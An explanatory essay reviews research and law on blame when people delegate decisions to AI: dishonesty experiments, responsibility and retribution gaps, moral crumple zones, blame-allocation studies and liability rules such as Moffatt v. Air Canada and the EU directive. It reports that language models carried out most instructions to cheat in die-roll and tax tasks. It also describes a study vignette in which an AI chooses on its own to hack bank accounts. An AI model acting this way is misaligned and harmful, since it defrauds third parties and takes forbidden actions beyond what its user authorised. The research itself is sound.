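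Experiments can also look for a blame motive by varying whether others know about the delegation. In the economic games of *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), participants could let an AI decide for them. They delegated 42% of decisions when this was hidden from others and 38% when it was visible. If they had wanted a public excuse, they should have delegated more when others could see it, because an AI can serve as a public excuse only if other people know about it. Participants may instead have expected others to treat them worse for using AI.

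### Do people behave worse when an AI is involved?

Tontrup and Sprigman (2025), in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, used a dictator game in which participants divided $10 between themselves and a recipient. Participants could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. This made the experiment take much longer, but about 35% did it. Those who involved ChatGPT gave the recipient significantly less money.

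Participants chose whether to use ChatGPT, so it may not have caused this. People who already planned to give little may have been the most interested in using it. Tontrup and Sprigman answer this objection in two ways. They ran a control version that replaced ChatGPT with an ordinary computer program and kept the procedure and social distance the same. They also found that prosocial participants, who would normally give more, were more likely to use ChatGPT. If that were the only difference between the groups, the ChatGPT users should have given more.

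Neither answer settles whether using ChatGPT makes people give less. A generous person who wants to be selfish just this once, and feels bad about it, would have a particular reason to choose ChatGPT, but might have given less without it too. Assigning ChatGPT to participants at random would separate its effect from the kind of person who chooses it.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, did use random assignment. Their 597 participants saw ten die rolls and earned from one cent for reporting a one to six cents for reporting a six. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had to let a machine report for them. The researchers varied how people instructed the machine.

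| Who reported | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Machine with rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Machine with training data | Picked an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of examples | About 50% |
| Machine with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

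A second experiment with 801 people gave very similar rates among those who chose to delegate. The dial makes the contrast look somewhat starker, because only one of its seven settings counted as honest. But the pattern also held when Köbis and colleagues analyzed the reported numbers instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest groups.

Their explanation is that a vague goal lets people profit from a lie without spelling it out. This is a theory about conscience, since the experiment had no evaluators to fear. It remains an inference, because the researchers asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern. Vagueness also cannot fully explain the dishonesty, because people who wrote explicit rules for the machine were still less honest than those who reported for themselves, a result the researchers had not anticipated.

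When people instructed machines and human agents in ordinary language, they did not ask the machines to cheat much more. In a later experiment, 390 people wrote die-roll instructions for both kinds of agent, and the researchers found no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more. In a tax game, where undeclared income reduced a donation to the Red Cross, people asked machines to declare 82.9% of their income on average and human agents to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

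Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although they earned more by complying. Four language models from 2023 and 2024 carried out about 95% of such instructions in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax game. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced compliance the most, while more general reminders about honesty often failed. Someone who wants a dishonest job done may therefore find it easier to get a machine to do it than a person, even if the machine offers no better excuse.

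## Who should answer when a deployed AI system does harm?

These experiments measure how people assign blame, but they cannot show who deserves it. People debating harm by AI often mix up three claims. Some philosophers argue that in certain cases nobody is morally responsible, which they call a responsibility gap. Feier and colleagues worry that a responsible person or company will escape blame. Others worry that the wrong person will be blamed, usually an operator with little control over the system. It matters which claim is true, because pursuing a company makes sense if it is dodging blame but is unjust if nobody did anything wrong.

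### Can a harm have nobody responsible for it?

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. When an ordinary machine works as its manual describes, the operator can predict what it will do, and so has control and is responsible for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down their own house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

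Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory upset this arrangement because they change their own rules. In one of Matthias's examples, an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting loses someone a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had adjusted its settings to events in the building. Better engineering would not remove the problem, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or accept that nobody can justly be held responsible for some of the harm they do.

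He concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling the elevator without a proper warning. He treats this as a separate matter, but it weakens his argument. A company that cannot predict a particular error can often predict that errors of that kind will happen. The company also decides whether to sell or use the system, for what purpose and with what checks.

Several philosophers, including Daniel Tigard in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), deny that responsibility gaps exist. According to Kneer and Christen's *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024), Sven Nyholm argues that people who put an autonomous system to work are its supervisors, and that supervisors must sometimes answer for harm done by those they supervise. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that gaps may exist, but think the technology's benefits can outweigh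 them in some areas.

Nyholm's argument is convincing when a supervisor ignored a known risk. It is less convincing when the supervisor took every reasonable precaution, because people usually excuse a careful manager whose employee does something unforeseeable. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how often AI does harm when no one was careless, which is partly an empirical question.

### The urge to punish someone anyway

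Danaher (2016) argues in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* that when something causes harm, people want to punish a wrongdoer. If the machine cannot deserve punishment and no human does, that desire has no fitting target, which Danaher calls a retribution gap. He thinks this gap is much harder to close than a gap in legal liability, because an insurer can pay for a loss it did not cause, but nobody can take a deserved punishment on someone else's behalf.

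Danaher fears that people will then punish someone who does not deserve it, or that companies will learn to steer the anger toward their machines. He also thinks people may lose trust in the law if it keeps punishing no one. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018, people there attacked self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had no connection to the crash. Feier and colleagues see this as a possible sign of the gap. But the attackers may only have wanted the cars off their streets. The crash also had possible culprits other than the car, including the company and the safety driver at the wheel.

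People's views about punishing machines are not very consistent. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) found that participants wanted to punish automated agents for legal offenses even though they did not expect this to deter anyone or achieve retribution. Participants were also unwilling to let an AI own the assets it would need to pay damages.

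In *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, Kraaijeveld (2019) replies that an urge to punish does not justify punishment when there is no clear candidate for blame. He uses a debunking argument, which tries to show that an intuition comes from a source that gives no reason to trust it. He compares the urge to an implicit bias, which people can take responsibility for even if they did not choose to have it. He thinks people should restrain the urge rather than look for someone to punish.

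Danaher believes that wrongdoers deserve retribution, so he would not accept a general argument against retribution. But a retributivist has no reason to punish an innocent person either, so both philosophers can agree on restraint when nobody is at fault. Those cases are hard to identify, and a careless company has an obvious interest in describing its failure as an accident that nobody could have prevented.

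### When the nearest person takes the blame

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a human operator can protect an automated system by absorbing the blame when it fails, just as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought the system had too much water and shut off the backup pumps. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident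 Blamed Primarily on Human Error."

Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes, but she objects that the public focused on the operators and paid too little attention to the people who designed the control room, ran the plant and regulated it. These people had shaped what the operators could see and do.

The same accident can make a human a moral crumple zone, blamed for the machine's failure, and let someone else hide behind the machine. This happens if the operator takes the blame while the company that chose the system avoids it. The 2022 experiment could not detect this, because evaluators could reward or punish only the delegator. The bank studies by Nyilasy and colleagues come closer, since their participants blamed an employee more for working with an AI, but they did not rate the employer.

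### Was the leniency in 2022 a mistake?

The 2022 experiment bears only on the claim that a responsible person can escape blame. It cannot show that a responsibility gap exists, because it measured how people react, and the gap concerns who deserves blame. Carro and Lagnado found that participants kept holding humans responsible, and they write that their results "run counter to the so-called responsibility gap." This is a mistake for the same reason, since those participants may have blamed people who did not deserve it, which is one of the dangers Danaher worries about.

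The delegators in 2022 also probably didn't deserve any blame. Agents of both kinds averaged about 4.2 errors in ten puzzles, so an agent's answer had about a 42% chance of costing the third person the bonus. Delegating would have reduced the risk from 60% to 42% for someone who had got six puzzles wrong, and raised it from 20% to 42% for someone who had got only two wrong. But people mostly delegated when they thought they had done badly, so evaluators had some reason to think better of them for delegating and no reason to think worse.

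Being lenient to delegators was therefore not a mistake in itself. But evaluators would need a reason to be more lenient to someone who delegated to a machine than to someone who delegated to an equally reliable person, since both did the same thing and exposed the third person to the same risk. The experiment was too small to establish that evaluators were more lenient when the delegate was a machine.

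Feier and colleagues also link their result to the retribution gap, writing that people are willing to "re-allocate punishment" when artificial agents do harm. Their design cannot show this, because evaluators had no one else to punish.

### How people divide blame between humans and machines

Kneer and Christen compared human and artificial agents directly, using a much more serious harm. Their 307 participants in the United States, Japan and Germany read about a general who sends an aircraft to attack an enemy factory. The pilot, a human in half of the stories and an autonomous AI system in the other half, instead bombs surrendering soldiers. Participants rated responsibility from 1 to 7.

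In all three countries, participants held the general more responsible when the pilot was an AI than when it was human, a medium-sized difference of 0.58 to 0.73 standard deviations. They held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one, but on average still rated it above the midpoint of the scale. The average rating for the general and the pilot together did not differ significantly between the two versions, so some of the responsibility seems to have moved from the pilot to the general.

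This result counts against the idea that machines protect delegators. Yet Kneer and Christen describe it as consistent with the 2022 experiment, because the general who sent an AI was rated less responsible than a human pilot who dropped the bombs himself. That compares a delegator with someone who did the harm directly. The relevant comparison is between the two generals, and the one who used the AI was judged more harshly. The study measured ratings rather than punishment and used only one story, so the result may not hold for everyday failures.

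Making an AI seem human could shift some blame from the company to the AI. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) told 101 participants about a video company whose AI had shown violent clips to a three-year-old. Some were told that the AI was named Tony, could make intentional decisions and liked playing the guitar. Participants divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its management team, the programmer, the company and the government. The humanlike description raised the AI's average share from 5.8% to 10.2% and lowered the company's from 29.5% to 23.2%.

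The evidence that the company benefited is weak. Joo used one-sided tests, which count only differences in one direction, and got p-values of 0.04 for the AI and 0.045 for the company. Ordinary two-sided tests would double these to about 0.08 and 0.09. A one-sided test is especially hard to justify for the company, because Joo had not predicted which party would benefit. In another of her experiments, participants rated each party separately, so blaming the AI more did not require blaming anyone else less. Describing the AI as humanlike again raised its rating, from 2.36 to 3.03 out of 7, but the company's rating also rose slightly, from 5.63 to 6.04, though that rise could be due to chance.

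In their March 2026 study, Carro and Lagnado added a developer to their story about an AI that hacks bank accounts. In one version, the user ordered the hacking, and the developer had released the AI despite knowing from tests that it could help attack banks. In the other, the user asked only for money and went grocery shopping, leaving the AI unsupervised, and the developer had not tested it properly. The 159 participants rated each party's blame from 0 to 100.

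| Who chose to hack | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI | Blame on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |
| The AI | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |

Blame on the developer stayed close to 80 regardless of who chose to hack. When the AI chose, the user's blame was about 13 points lower than in an earlier version of the story that did not mention a developer, even though the new story also made the user look more careless. The AI's blame rating did not change significantly. A user may therefore escape more blame by pointing to a careless developer than by pointing to the AI. However, the drop in the user's blame is barely significant (p = 0.044) and comes from comparing groups in separate experiments.

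The developer behaved badly in both versions, so the study cannot show how people would judge a developer who tested the system properly and still missed the danger, which is the case that matters most for the responsibility gap.

Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that an AI asked a person for money and the person chose to hack. Participants rated that person's blame at 94, compared with 74 for an AI that made the same choice. People seem willing to blame an AI, but less than they would blame a human for the same act.

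### What liability rules can and cannot fix

Feier and colleagues suggest rules that hold companies, and ultimately individuals, liable for the harm their artificial agents cause. They think such rules matter even more if consumers are reluctant to punish. The case for liability does not depend on their experiment, because victims need compensation whether or not the public is angry, and a company that has to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. Liability can also apply when nobody deserves moral blame, so it can provide compensation without settling the dispute about responsibility.

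In the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the airline's argument, held it responsible for all the information on its website and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a wrong statement rather than an action that an AI took on its own. Air Canada was also the only defendant, so the tribunal did not have to divide liability between the airline and a software supplier.

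California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from defending against a lawsuit by arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. The victim still has to prove the claim, and defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it. They can also argue that others share the fault, so a developer and a deployer can still blame each other. Under the law, the maker of Matthias's elevator could not blame the elevator, but could argue that nobody could have foreseen the delay.

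The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims don't have to prove fault, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. If technical complexity makes either point excessively difficult to prove, courts can presume it once the victim shows that it is likely. This addresses a problem that Carro and Lagnado also raise: the many companies and technical parts behind an AI system make causation hard to establish. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to adopt the rules, which cover products placed on the market after that date.

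The directive mainly applies to manufacturers, including software developers. A business that only uses an AI system is generally not covered, although one that substantially modifies the system can count as its manufacturer. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies must then divide the bill among themselves. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination alone. Passengers who paid more because of an airline's pricing software, or people whom a bank's AI unfairly refused a loan, would need to rely on other laws.

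People can also punish a company without going to court. Customers can leave, employees can protest and the company can lose its reputation, and for a large airline any of these could cost far more than C$650. The 2022 experiment is closer to these reactions than to a lawsuit, because evaluators could treat the delegator however they liked without having to prove anything. If people really are more forgiving when a machine fails, liability rules will not make them less so.

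A case from Stanford suggests that blaming an algorithm does not always work outside court either. In its first round of COVID-19 vaccinations in 2020, the medical center gave doses to only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians, while some administrators and remote workers were on the list. Joo recounts that the leadership apologized and blamed the oversight on a "very complex" algorithm. At least 100 residents protested, and some chanted "Algorithm sucks" while holding signs that read "We don't trust them."
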